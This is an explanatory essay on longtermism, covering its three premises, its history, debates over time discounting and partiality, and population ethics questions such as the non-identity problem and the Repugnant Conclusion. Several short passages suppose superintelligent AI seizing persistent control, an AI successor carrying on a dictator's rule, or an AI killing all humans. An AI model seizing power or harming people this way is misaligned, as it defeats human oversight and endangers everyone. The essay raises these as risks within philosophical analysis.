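# Longtermism, the Moral Claims of Future People, and the Utopia-or-Extinction View of Superintelligence

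## What longtermism claims and where it came from

Longtermism is the view in moral philosophy that making the long-term future go better is one of the key moral priorities of our time. Its supporters want governments, charities and individuals to devote more money and more careers to improving the lives of people who do not exist yet. *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), uses "the far future" for everything from about 100 years after a decision onwards, whereas it notes that a pundit who takes the long view usually talks about the next five or ten years. The 100-year starting point has no matching upper limit, so the term covers both the year 2200 and the last years in which humans could live on Earth, perhaps a billion years from now.

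People use the word "longtermism" for two claims that start from the same short argument. The modest one is that the far future deserves a place among our main moral concerns, and the more ambitious one is that it matters more than anything else we affect.

### The argument in three premises

In *Longtermism*, a short introduction on his website, MacAskill bases the argument for longtermism on three premises: future people count morally, there could be very many of them, and what we do today can change how well their lives go.

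The least contested of these premises is that future people count. MacAskill's example is nuclear waste. Nobody would leave it in an open desert just because it won't start to leak for several centuries, since the leak would still harm the people living then. The premise does not require giving everyone equal weight. A parent can put her own children ahead of strangers, born or unborn, and still think it wrong to poison the strangers.

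Nobody knows how long humanity will last, so longtermists estimate the expected number of future people. The *expected value* of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) gives the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3, and then applies the same calculation to humanity. Suppose that ten billion people live in each century, and that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years. Surviving for those ten million centuries would mean 10<sup>17</sup> lives, so a 0.1% chance of it gives 10<sup>14</sup>, or 100 trillion, expected lives, over 10,000 times the number of people alive today. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley regard 0.1% as cautious, since anyone who picks a lower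 figure must be more than 99.9% sure that humanity will not last that long. A critic can reply that even a small risk of extinction, if it recurred in every century, would push the chance of lasting a billion years far below 0.1%.

The premise that we can affect future lives needs more defence, because most of what people do has no foreseeable effect after a century or two. Greaves and colleagues respond by comparing the world to a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is rolling, nobody can predict where it will be in an hour, but once it drops into a hole, it stays there. The hole represents a *persistent state*, a condition of the world that, once it arises, will probably last for an extremely long time. Human extinction is the clearest example. Even if we can predict nothing else about the year 3000, we can predict that nobody would be alive then if humanity had gone extinct.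 On this argument, we can affect the far future by changing the odds that the world enters one persistent state rather than another in the near term.

This is why longtermists are interested in *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. An engineered virus that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people went on living under it.

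Greaves and MacAskill pay particular attention to *superintelligence*, meaning artificial systems that greatly exceed human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Beating every grandmaster at chess would not be enough to qualify, because a superintelligent system would also far outperform the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work. Such a system could copy itself indefinitely and would not age, so if it gained control of civilisation, it might keep control for as long as civilisation lasted. That would be another persistent state, and whether it was good or bad would depend on the system's goals.

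### What strong longtermism adds

Someone could accept all three premises and still give most of her money to malaria charities. She would be a longtermist because she would see the far future as one priority among several. *Strong longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today, requires further premises.

The case for strong longtermism assumes that future people count fully, so a benefit does not lose weight merely because it comes later. Greaves and MacAskill regard this assumption as close to essential, because their argument would fail if later welfare counted for even modestly less with each passing year. The case also assumes that benefits to different people add up, so that a very large number of lives can outweigh a smaller number. A strong longtermist must also be willing to act on expected value when the chance that a project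 makes any difference is tiny, and Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may need this. The case for preventing extinction usually also requires the view that it is good for additional happy people to exist, but the case for improving the lives of people who will exist in any case does not.

Strong longtermism also requires some way of spending $100 whose expected benefits more than a century from now are many times larger than what the same money can achieve by distributing insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. Greaves and MacAskill use bednets as their benchmark because they save a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives for every $100. Even if the future is vast, no project will meet this requirement if the effects of everything we can do fade quickly enough.

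Philosophers distinguish two versions of strong longtermism. The *axiological* version concerns how good our options are, and the *deontic* version concerns what we ought to do. A person can accept the axiological judgement that giving away half her income would have the best results, yet reject the deontic judgement that keeping it is wrong.

Greaves and MacAskill spell out the axiological version as a pair of claims about the most important decisions that people face today:

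- Any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future.
- Any option that is close to the best overall does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

Suppose a government can fund one of three projects, and we score each by how much more good it would do than wasting the money. Say a vaccination campaign scores 10 in the near future and 5 in the far future, a programme against engineered pandemics scores 2 and 500, and a concert hall scores 3 and 0. Both claims hold here, because the pandemic programme is the only option near the top overall, it is also the best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future. But one claim can hold without the other. If one project did 10 units of good in each period and its rivals did none, the best option overall would also be the best for the far future, but it would do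 no more good there than in the near future.

The scores stand for what someone could reasonably expect at the time of the decision, so a search for dangerous asteroids can be the right choice even if it finds none.

The thesis only compares options with one another. In the invented example, vaccination does five times as much near-term good as the pandemic programme, and a strong longtermist doesn't need to play that down. Greaves and MacAskill claim that the available far-future benefits are many times larger than the near-future ones, but they deny that the near-future benefits are small in any absolute sense.

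The thesis also covers few decisions. Greaves and MacAskill apply it to societies and individuals deciding how to spend money that can go to any cause, and to the choice of a career. They do not apply it to choosing where to shop, because nobody can foresee how that choice affects the far future and they think its effects plausibly cancel out. They leave open whether it extends to the decision to have a child. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) similarly describe the standard case for longtermism as one about a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

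The deontic version turns the pair of claims into duties. In the same important decisions, one ought to choose an option that is close to the best for the far future, and one ought to choose an option that does much more good there than in the near future. This does not follow from the axiological version alone, since many people think morality often lets us do less than the best. Greaves and MacAskill try to get from the axiological version to the deontic one by arguing that such permissions shrink as the stakes rise.

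Even longtermism's proponents are more confident in some of these claims than in others. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, MacAskill said he felt very confident that the long-term future should be one of our priorities. He called the idea that it is the most important priority much more controversial, and he was less happy to defend it in public.

### Where the idea came from

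Concern for future generations is much older than the word "longtermism". The oral constitution of the Iroquois Confederacy, for instance, requires leaders to consider coming generations as well as the present one. Longtermists took a more exact idea, impartiality over time, from modern moral philosophy. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian philosopher at Cambridge, held that when a person lives makes no difference to the value of her happiness. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician, took the same position in his 1928 work on how much a nation should save. Greaves and MacAskill cite both men in support of giving later welfare its full weight.

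Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher, made future people a subject in their own right in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He saw that our choices affect which people will be born, how many there will be, and how well they will live. That raises the question of how to compare outcomes that contain different people, which is now studied in a field called population ethics.

In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom argued that because space could support so many lives, anyone who wants the greatest total welfare should maximise the chance that humanity eventually settles it. Nick Beckstead reached a related conclusion from somewhat broader assumptions in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that what matters most is doing what is best for the general path along which our descendants develop over millions of years and more. That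 path includes both survival and the quality of what survives.

By then the idea had followers but no name. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how individuals can best help the world, and they were usually called "people interested in x-risk reduction". MacAskill coined "longtermism" in 2017 (Steele 2022, *Longtermism*). He first defined it as the ambitious claim that the most important determinant of an action's value is how it affects the very long-run future. Two years later he proposed keeping the word for the modest claim and calling the ambitious one "strong longtermism". He expected the modest claim to appeal to many people and the ambitious one to meet a lot of resistance. He also had in mind environmentalists, who think protecting the environment is important without thinking it always comes first. Readers of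 older texts therefore have to check which claim an author is defending.

Two books then took the idea to a wider public. *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, focuses on existential risk and gives his own probability estimates for several of the risks. Ord also offers a reason to care about the future that does not depend on adding up welfare. Past generations worked and made sacrifices that benefit us, and since we can do so little for them in return, we can honour that debt by helping the people who come after us. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* followed in August 2022, and Steele describes a barrage of media coverage and endorsements from Elon Musk and others.

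Academic publishing was slower. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a peer-reviewed volume from Oxford University Press, collects thirty chapters by supporters and critics, including philosophers, economists, psychologists and lawyers. The editors point out that familiar calls for long-term thinking about poverty or the climate look ahead by decades or perhaps a century, while longtermists consider thousands or even millions of years. The contributors disagree about whether to accept any version of longtermism, whether anyone can predict and control events that far ahead, which priorities would follow, and how political institutions would have to change.

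### The steps of the argument

Between the claim that a person born in the year 3000 matters and the forecast that superintelligence will bring either utopia or extinction lie several separate steps, and a reader can get off at any of them:

1. Distance in time does not by itself reduce the moral weight of a person's welfare.
2. It is good that future people with good lives exist, so it would be a loss if they never did.
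3. The future could hold so many lives that even a small reduction in existential risk is worth more than the other good we could do with the same resources.
4. We can foresee the far-future effects of some actions well enough to choose between them.
5. When so much is at stake and the cost to us is modest, we ought to do what is best for the far future.
6. The existential risk that matters most comes from superintelligence, which will bring either a near-best future, one that realises most of the value that could feasibly have been achieved, or human extinction.

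The last step is a prediction about technology, and someone can reject it while accepting every step before it. Greaves and MacAskill describe futures that are neither utopia nor extinction. In one, an authoritarian leader uses superintelligence to dominate the world, then hands power to an artificial successor that shares his goals, and a large civilisation continues under his ideology after his death. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* also ends with three possibilities: a long and magnificent future, an untimely end, and what Greaves and colleagues call "a permanent rut". Anyone who expects either utopia or extinction has to explain why a permanent rut is so unlikely.

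## Whether distance in time reduces moral weight

Suppose one child will die of a fever next week, and another child, just like the first, will die of the same fever in 2400. The argument for longtermism starts from the claim that these two deaths are equally bad.

### The case for equal weight

Longtermists think that distance in time, like distance in space, doesn't by itself make a person's life matter less. Most people already accept this about space. A surgeon who operates by video link on a patient 10,000 kilometres away doesn't think that this patient's life is worth less than the life of someone in the next room. The distance is a good reason for caution only because it may make the operation more likely to fail.

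Sidgwick and Ramsey both reasoned as utilitarians, and Ramsey blamed the habit of discounting later enjoyments on a weak imagination. But people who reject utilitarianism can also hold that distance in time does not reduce moral weight. John Rawls, probably utilitarianism's most prominent twentieth-century critic, followed Sidgwick on this point. *Values in Time Discounting* quotes his remark that location in time "is not a rational ground for having more or less regard" for something. The political philosopher Simon Caney, another critic of utilitarianism, gives the reason that a person's place in time does not affect how deserving she is or how pressing her needs are (reported in Mogensen 2019, *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*).

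In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener uses a thought experiment to separate distance in time from everything that usually comes with it. In it, the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years and then carry on, without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is tomorrow, it is now a thousand years away, but you still have just as much reason to buy a present today.

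The economist Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit reached a similar conclusion in *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992). They argued that the usual reasons for discounting concern factors that only tend to accompany distance in time, such as uncertainty, and that planners should account for those factors directly.

Impatience is easier to defend within a single life than between generations. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) uses the example of a basketball fan who would rather see her team win in 2022 than in 2030. Her preference may have no justification, but neither does her support for the team, and anyone who thinks morality is about satisfying preferences has to count both. Between generations, one person makes the sacrifice and another benefits, so there is no single person whose impatience we could satisfy.

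### Three reasons to discount

Economists do discount the future when they assess public projects. The *social discount rate* is the minimum return that a project must earn to justify giving up consumption today. The standard way to calculate it is the Ramsey formula:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, *η*, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If *η* is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who consumes twice as much. The last term, *δ*, is the rate of *pure time preference*, the rate at which welfare itself loses weight with each year of delay. If *δ* is 1%, *η* is 1.5 and *g* is 2%, then *r* is 4%, and a project that costs £100 today must return at least £104 next year.

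The formula helps separate three reasons for discounting. One is that later people will probably be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them. The term *ηg* covers this reason, which applies to money and not to welfare. An extra £10 would benefit a rich descendant less than it would benefit us, but a migraine would be just as bad for her. If we expected our descendants to be poorer than us, the term would be negative and would increase the weight given to an extra pound for them.

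Another reason to discount future benefits is that they may never arrive. A flood barrier that would protect a city in 2300 is useless if nobody is alive then. The economist Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate change for the British government, rejected pure time preference as ethically indefensible, but he still set *δ* at 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of human extinction. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* also defends a positive rate on grounds of risk. Someone who discounts for this reason can still hold that people in 2300 count fully if they exist.

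The remaining reason is lateness as such, and only this one conflicts with counting future people fully.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, disagreed with Stern and used 1.5% for *δ*. Stern's overall discount rate was 1.4%, while Nordhaus, who relied on observed returns to capital, arrived at 4.5% (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018, *Discounting disentangled*). Preventing £1 million of climate damage a century from now is worth about £250,000 today at Stern's rate, but only about £12,000 at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus attributed Stern's impartiality to the British utilitarian tradition, but Mogensen replies that most moral philosophers share this impartiality, including opponents of utilitarianism such as Rawls.

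### Why a small rate is enough to defeat strong longtermism

A constant rate of pure time preference reduces the moral weight of a future life by the same percentage for each additional year between now and then. The table shows how many future lives would have the same weight as one life today.

| Pure time preference | In 500 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.6 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
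| 1% a year | 145 | 21,000 | 1.6 × 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 1.5% a year | 1,710 | 2.9 million | 4.6 × 10<sup>64</sup> |

At a discount rate of 1% a year, saving one person today would be better than saving 20,000 people a thousand years from now. Few people would accept that if asked directly, which is an argument against a constant rate.

Discounting also drastically reduces the weight of the future as a whole. Suppose that ten billion people live in every century, forever. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the next hundred years carry 63% of the total weight, and all later centuries together carry 37%. Without discounting, even a future of a billion years would weigh about ten million times as much as the next century. Strong longtermists rely on that ratio to argue that a tiny change in humanity's chances is worth pursuing. A rate of just 0.1% reduces the ratio to about ten. A constant yearly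 risk of extinction would shrink the expected future in the same way, but because future people might never exist, not because they would matter less.

Discounting can outweigh even a very large future population. The biggest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table has 10<sup>45</sup> lives, most of them digital, spread across the Milky Way. If all these lives took place 10,500 years from now, an annual discount rate of 1% would give them less combined weight than one life today.

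### What economists recommend

Greaves and MacAskill describe support for a zero rate as almost universal among moral philosophers and reasonably widespread among economists. The best evidence on economists comes from Drupp and colleagues, who surveyed more than 200 academics with publications on social discounting. Respondents had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect several generations. For each part of the Ramsey formula, they gave a single figure meant to hold worldwide and for more than 100 years. They also gave the discount rate they would recommend and the range they would accept.

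In a survey by Drupp and colleagues, the most common answer for the rate of pure time preference was zero, but the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%. They therefore could not confirm the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's statement that there is a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. Greaves and MacAskill report that 38% of respondents to the same survey agreed with Ramsey and Stern.

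The experts agreed more about the overall discount rate. Their recommendations ran from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2% and a mean of 2.3%. Yet 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, and more than three-quarters could accept 2%. Most did not derive their recommendation from the simple Ramsey formula, and many wanted to account for uncertainty or fairness between generations in other ways.

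The median of 0.5% may partly reflect the risk of extinction rather than how much lateness matters. The survey asked for a "rate of societal pure time preference (or utility discount rate)", so an economist who agreed with Stern could have entered a positive figure to cover that risk. The respondents' expertise in discounting also doesn't make them experts on the moral question. If lateness alone did justify a 0.5% rate, strong longtermism would be hard to defend, since an endless future with a stable population would weigh only about one and a half times as much as the next century. The survey does show that longtermists can't assume that economists will accept a zero rate.

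### Partiality towards kin and contemporaries

Caney's argument assumes that we may care less about someone only if something about her makes her count for less. Mogensen disagrees. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think she has a higher moral status or expect other people to share his priorities. Philosophers call such reasons *agent-relative* because they depend on how the person who acts is related to the person affected. Even Stern thought an argument from such relationships had some force.

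*The Environmental Impacts of the Coronavirus* makes a cruder appeal to partiality against Stern and Ramsey. It argues that people don't treat strangers in Yemen or Syria like their fellow citizens, since countries typically spend less than 1% of their national income on aid, and that a moral demand that ignores human nature is a poor basis for policy. But partiality toward fellow citizens does not by itself give anyone a reason to favor the Yemenis of today over the Yemenis of 2300. That would require a kind of partiality that weakens with distance in time.

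Mogensen argues that kinship gives us a reason to put less weight on people further in the future. Under common-sense morality, we may strongly favour the next generation, who are our children or our nephews and nieces. We may favour our grandchildren somewhat less, and so on down the generations. He calls this *discounting for kinship*.

Parfit objected that family ties make no difference when we inflict grave harm. Mogensen answers with the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Many people who would divert it think doing so would be wrong if the one person were their own child.

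Parfit's other objection limits the discount more. Family ties give our descendants extra weight on top of what we owe to everyone, so only the extra should disappear as the ties fade. We should never care less about a remote descendant than about a living stranger. Mogensen accepts this, and it rules out the constant rates in the table. To discount people 500 years from now as heavily as a 1.5% rate would, we would have to value one of our own over 1,710 living strangers, which he considers excessive clan loyalty.

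Kinship also gives little reason to favor aid to poor countries today, the usual alternative to longtermist projects. A London donor deciding between bednets and pandemic prevention is choosing between strangers in malarial regions today and people who will live centuries from now. If she has no family ties to either group, kinship gives her no reason to prefer the first. Mogensen makes the same point about rich countries choosing between development aid now and emissions cuts that would protect poor countries later.

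Mogensen thinks the problem largely disappears when humanity acts as a whole. Suppose two mothers can together save exactly two of three drowning children: the son of one, the daughter of the other, and a child neither of them knows. Neither mother has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two. Everyone alive today might likewise have reason together to favour the next generation, because collectively its members are our children. No living person is a stranger to humanity as a whole, so the weight we owe strangers no longer seems to limit how far we can discount future people. But human beings discovered on another planet would be strangers to all of us, and Mogensen concludes that the same limit still applies. He suggests that the weight of future people should never fall below 1/500 of our own.

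A discount of that size changes which project is better only if the far-future project would otherwise do less than 500 times as much good. If a project would do 100 times as much good in the far future as bednets do now, dividing by 500 makes bednets the better choice. If it would do a million times as much good, it is still better by a factor of 2,000. The 100 trillion expected lives in the estimate by Greaves and colleagues would shrink to the equivalent of 200 billion, which is still about 25 times the number of people alive today. Mogensen himself accepts that the interests of a large enough future population could dominate our decisions. He considers other ties, such as the solidarity between people who live through the same historical events, but thinks they are too weak to justify much discounting.

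Greaves and MacAskill likewise acknowledge that some plausible accounts of partiality, including those of Mogensen and the philosopher Kieran Setiya, favour our contemporaries over people in the far future. But they doubt that any of these accounts supports enough discounting to undermine the argument.

### Whether we can care about lives we can't imagine

Riedener agrees that kinship is not enough to outweigh the claims of vast numbers of future people, and he thinks friendship, gratitude and compensation for past wrongs fail for the same reason. Each gives us grounds to do more for some people than for strangers, but helping a quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything else. He therefore looks for reasons to care less about far-future people than about strangers alive now.

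Riedener's first argument concerns authenticity. He assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods such as friendship and achievement, and that life in a million years will be radically different from ours. Our descendants might enjoy an art form made of moving magnets, which they can sense and we can't. If we work to bring about such lives, we promote goods that we can't appreciate. He compares this to complimenting a chef on a soup after losing one's sense of taste. By contrast, someone who gives to Oxfam doesn't know exactly whom she will help, but she understands what makes their lives go well.

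His second reason concerns meaning in our own lives. A sperm donor and the woman who raises the resulting child have both contributed to that child's happy life. Riedener thinks this adds far more meaning to the mother's life than to the donor's, because the child's character and friendships reflect her care, while the donor had almost no influence on them. Our relation to people in a million years is like the donor's relation to the child, but with vastly more chance events in between.

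Riedener argues that in some contexts our contemporaries have priority, however many far-future people are at stake. He concedes to longtermists that if we only divided the value of future lives by some factor, even 100,000, the number of those lives would still be overwhelming. But he thinks a life in which every decision served the distant future, with present people as tie-breakers, would be so alienated that morality could not demand it. He declines to say exactly when the priority applies, and he thinks we should do much more for the far future than we do now.

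Riedener's first reason is less convincing when the aim is to prevent something terrible. We don't need to understand the art of the year 5000 to see what would be wrong with a prison camp then. He also admits that if hedonists are right that pleasure is all that makes a life good, we can appreciate future pleasure well enough. Neither point answers his argument about meaning, but that argument concerns what we have reason to do with our lives. It gives us no grounds for thinking that the death in 2400 is less bad than the death next week, so it counts against the deontic version of strong longtermism but not the axiological version.

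## Whether it is good that future people exist

Someone can believe that a death in 2400 is as bad as a death next week and still deny that it would be bad if the people of 2400 never existed. A child who dies of a fever in 2400 loses the rest of her life, but if humanity dies out in 2300, she is never born.

Longtermists often defend two claims together that need separate arguments. The first is that people who will exist count fully, and the second is that it is good to bring more people with good lives into existence. MacAskill's nuclear waste example relies only on the first claim, because somebody will probably live near the site whatever we do. The usual case for preventing extinction also relies on the second.

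*The New Moral Mathematics*, Setiya's critical review of *What We Owe the Future*, gives a calculation that depends on whether it is good that future people exist. If humanity survives for another million years at a tenth of its present size, 8 trillion more people will live. A utilitarian who could either save a million lives today or lower the risk of extinction by one in a million should lower the risk, which is worth 8 million lives in expectation. But the million people are already alive and would die, whereas nearly all of the others would never exist.

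### The non-identity problem

Most policies that affect the far future also change who lives in it. Parfit imagined a society that must choose between depleting and conserving its natural resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for people now and much worse for people later. Suppose that people three centuries from now would have a welfare of 4 under Depletion and 8 under Conservation, where 0 is a life neither good nor bad for the person living it. Depletion seems clearly worse than Conservation.

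But the choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a child conceived a month later is a different child. After three centuries, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. This creates the *non-identity problem*. A woman with a welfare of 4 under Depletion can't complain that she could have had 8, because she would never have been born under Conservation. Her life is worth living, so Depletion has not made her worse off.

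The non-identity problem is a difficulty for *person-affecting views*, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Depletion is worse for nobody, so on a simple person-affecting view it is no worse than Conservation. Such a view would also give longtermists little reason to act, since nearly anything we do for the people of 2400 will change who they are.

Some philosophers therefore adopt a "wide" person-affecting view. As Greaves and MacAskill describe it, we match each person in the smaller population with someone in the larger one and compare the welfare of each pair. Depletion then counts as worse, since each person at 4 has a counterpart at 8. But the comparison no longer depends on what happens to particular individuals, and that dependence was much of the appeal of a person-affecting view.

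### The total view and the Repugnant Conclusion

On the total view, one population is better than another if its total welfare is greater, whoever its members are. Conservation is better than Depletion because it contains more welfare, and extinction is a vast loss because it prevents all the welfare that later people would have had. The total view can also rank any two populations, however different in size, which many other views can't.

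The best-known problem with the total view is what Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 trillion, so their world is better on this view. Steele (2022) points out in *Neutrality about creating good lives* that, on this view, adding enough lives just above zero could make up for any loss to people alive today.

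Giving up the total view is not enough to avoid the conclusion, because Parfit also reached it by steps that look harmless. The first step adds another ten billion people at 50 to the ten billion at 100, without affecting anyone already there. The second redistributes welfare so that all 20 billion have 80, which raises the total from 1.5 trillion to 1.6 trillion and removes the inequality. Repeating these steps eventually produces an immense population whose lives are barely worth living. Anyone who rejects that result has to reject one of the steps or deny that a chain of improvements is an improvement overall.

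The philosopher Richard Chappell, replying to Setiya in *Puzzles for everyone*, points out that the same puzzle arises within a single life. A life of countless barely pleasant moments could contain more welfare than a century in utopia, yet few of us would choose it. We can't solve that puzzle by saying that extra good time has no value, since an early death would then be harmless. Chappell thinks the solution should also work for populations, and should allow that creating good enough lives has value.

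*Critical-level views* try to do this. On these views, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level. If the level is 10, each person contributes her welfare minus 10, so the two trillion people at 1 contribute minus 18 trillion, while the ten billion at 100 contribute 900 billion. Extinction remains a huge loss as long as the welfare of future lives would average above 10.

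The difficulty is with lives whose welfare is between 0 and 10. Ten people with a welfare of 1 have lives worth living, but adding them lowers the total by 90. Adding one person in agony, with a welfare of minus 50, lowers it by only 60. So on this view it would be better to create the person in agony than the ten others.

A *critical-range view* replaces the single level with a range, say from 0 to 10. One population is better than another only if it ranks higher at every level in the range. Creating the person in agony is then no longer better than creating the ten others, but it isn't worse either.

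### Neutrality about creating people

Many people would object to the idea that adding happy people improves the world at all. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality favours making people happy but is neutral about making happy people. A couple who decide against having a child seem to wrong nobody, even if the child would have been happy, because no one misses out.

Most people think that a couple who know their child would live briefly and in agony ought not to have the child. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) defines the *asymmetry* as the view that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but need not create additional good ones. Steele credits the philosophers Johann Frick and Jacob Nebel with the compelling explanation that our reasons to give people welfare are conditional on their existence. Similarly, we have a reason to keep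 the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them.

The asymmetry becomes awkward when we apply it to whole populations. If miserable lives make the future worse and happy lives never make it better, then a future with one miserable life and a trillion wonderful ones is worse than one with no people. Every child also has some chance of a miserable life, so having children would always seem wrong. On softer versions of the asymmetry, good lives can make up for bad ones, but good lives beyond that add nothing.

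Chappell suspects that the asymmetry partly reflects effort, since giving someone a wonderful life takes years of work and not creating a miserable one takes none. To set effort aside, he imagines a colony of flourishing people who will pop into existence in a distant realm unless you prevent it. In *Reply to Chappell's "Rethinking the Asymmetry"*, the Center for Reducing Suffering answers that even if such lives contain positive value, one could argue that that value can't outweigh the worst suffering in them.

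Setiya relies on neutrality about good lives to resist strong longtermism. If he is right, "[o]ur ethical equations are not swamped by small risks of extinction" (quoted in Steele). He thinks many people see a bigger gap between world peace and the death of 99% of humanity than between that disaster and extinction, while longtermists think the second gap is bigger.

John Broome, another philosopher, showed that this neutrality is hard to contain. It can't mean that a world with an extra person is exactly as good as one without her. If it did, adding someone with a welfare of 4 and adding her with a welfare of 5 would be equally good, and 5 is plainly better. So the two worlds must be *incommensurate*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Steele uses an example from Wlodek Rabinowicz to show what follows (the names are added here):

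| Outcome | Ana's welfare | Bram's welfare | Cleo's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | never born |
| B | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | never born |

Moving from A to B only adds Cleo, so B is not worse than A. C is better than B, since it has more total welfare and shares it equally, so C is not worse than A either. But Bram is worse off in C than in A, and the only gain in return is Cleo's existence, which was supposed to make no difference.

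Gains can vanish in the same way. Moving from D to C only adds Cleo, so C is not better than D. B is worse than C, so B can't be better than D either. Yet Bram is better off in B than in D, and nobody is worse off.

Broome called this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it cancels out other goods and harms. Global warming will probably change the size of the world's population greatly, so he concluded that if adding people is neutral, we would have to regard warming as probably neutral too. Steele uses the same point against Setiya's example. Neutrality does remove the large gap between extinction and the death of 99% of humanity, but it plausibly also makes world peace incommensurate with extinction. She thinks that a less greedy version may be defensible, but that critics of longtermism would do better to attack its empirical assumptions.

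Chappell adds that if neutrality is right, utopia is no better than a barren rock, and a good enough party for people alive today could make up for the end of humanity. A critic replies in the comments on his essay that people today mostly want humanity to continue, and that much of what they do would lose its meaning if humanity ended. By this reasoning, neutrality would support an empty future only in a world where nobody cares what comes after them.

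Neutrality also has to be complete to block the argument from a large future. Beckstead distinguishes strict person-affecting views, which ignore additional people, from moderate ones, which give them less weight. If an additional life counts for 1% of an existing one, the 100 trillion expected lives in Greaves and colleagues' estimate still count for as much as 1 trillion existing lives.

### Reasons to prevent extinction without the total view

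Someone who thinks it isn't good to create people can still want to prevent extinction, most obviously because it would probably kill everyone alive. Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted work on AI risk would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If that catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the work would save 80,000 lives in expectation, fewer than the 250,000 that the same money would save if spent on bednets.

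However, the comparison depends heavily on the size of the risk. The 0.001-point figure assumes a 0.1% chance of catastrophe this century, while two older surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite had medians of 5%. At 5%, the same work would save 4 million people and easily beat bednets. This person-affecting reasoning, which Bostrom applied to superintelligence in 2026, can justify a lot of work on extinction risk. But deaths in this century are near-future effects, so the reasoning doesn't support strong longtermism.

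Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, notes that many people think extinction would be terrible for reasons beyond the deaths involved. Billions of people will also die if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, but others will outlive them. Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, has argued that much of what we value depends on others living on after us. A researcher looking for a cancer treatment that will take fifty years to develop would have little reason to continue if she knew that humanity would end in thirty.

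In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) offers a reason to preserve humanity that doesn't depend on what anyone alive now wants. He contrasts maximising the number of happy lives with responding to humanity's *final value*, the value it has for its own sake. According to *Why prevent human extinction?*, he compares humanity to wonders of nature. We want to preserve a great canyon because it is valuable, but we don't conclude that we should dig as many canyons as possible.

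These reasons weaken one argument against the asymmetry. People who reject the asymmetry often ask us to compare a world where humanity survives with one where it dies out, and expect us to prefer survival. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, following Christopher Meacham, replies that such cases bring in irrelevant intuitions about the value of species, traditions and knowledge. Someone who holds the asymmetry can share those intuitions.

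But the same reasons do not fully support strong longtermism. If humanity has final value, that value need not be a thousand times greater when a thousand times as many people live. A small population that lasted for a long time might preserve most of it. If this value does not grow with the number of lives, a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction no longer has enormous expected value.

### Populations that will exist either way

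Greaves and MacAskill accept that the case for preventing extinction may depend on controversial views about creating people, so they also rely on cases in which a large population will exist whatever we do. Suppose an authoritarian leader uses superintelligence to take over the world. He may want his civilisation to settle the stars, but so may the people who would have governed in his place. Preventing the takeover would then affect how well future people live more than how many there are.

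Suppose there will be a trillion people in either case, with a welfare of 2 under the tyranny and 8 without it. The future without the tyranny is better on the total view and on any critical-level view. It is also better on a wide person-affecting view, because each person at 2 has a counterpart at 8. Someone who is neutral about adding people can agree, since avoiding the tyranny adds nobody. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that their argument is robust to plausible variations in population ethics. They make similar claims about views that give priority to the worse off or are averse to risk, because the projects they recommend reduce the chance of catastrophe.

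Some AI cases fit this pattern better than others. If a superintelligent system killed all humans and filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing, the result would be equivalent to extinction in terms of welfare. Greaves and MacAskill think such machines might well have moral status, but the argument is stronger in the case of the human dictator, who would probably want human followers.

The argument also excludes "narrow" person-affecting views, on which two outcomes can't be compared if they contain different people, as the tyranny and its alternative certainly would. Greaves and MacAskill reject the narrow view as implausible for this reason. They have a good case, since anyone who holds the narrow view must also deny that Depletion is worse than Conservation.

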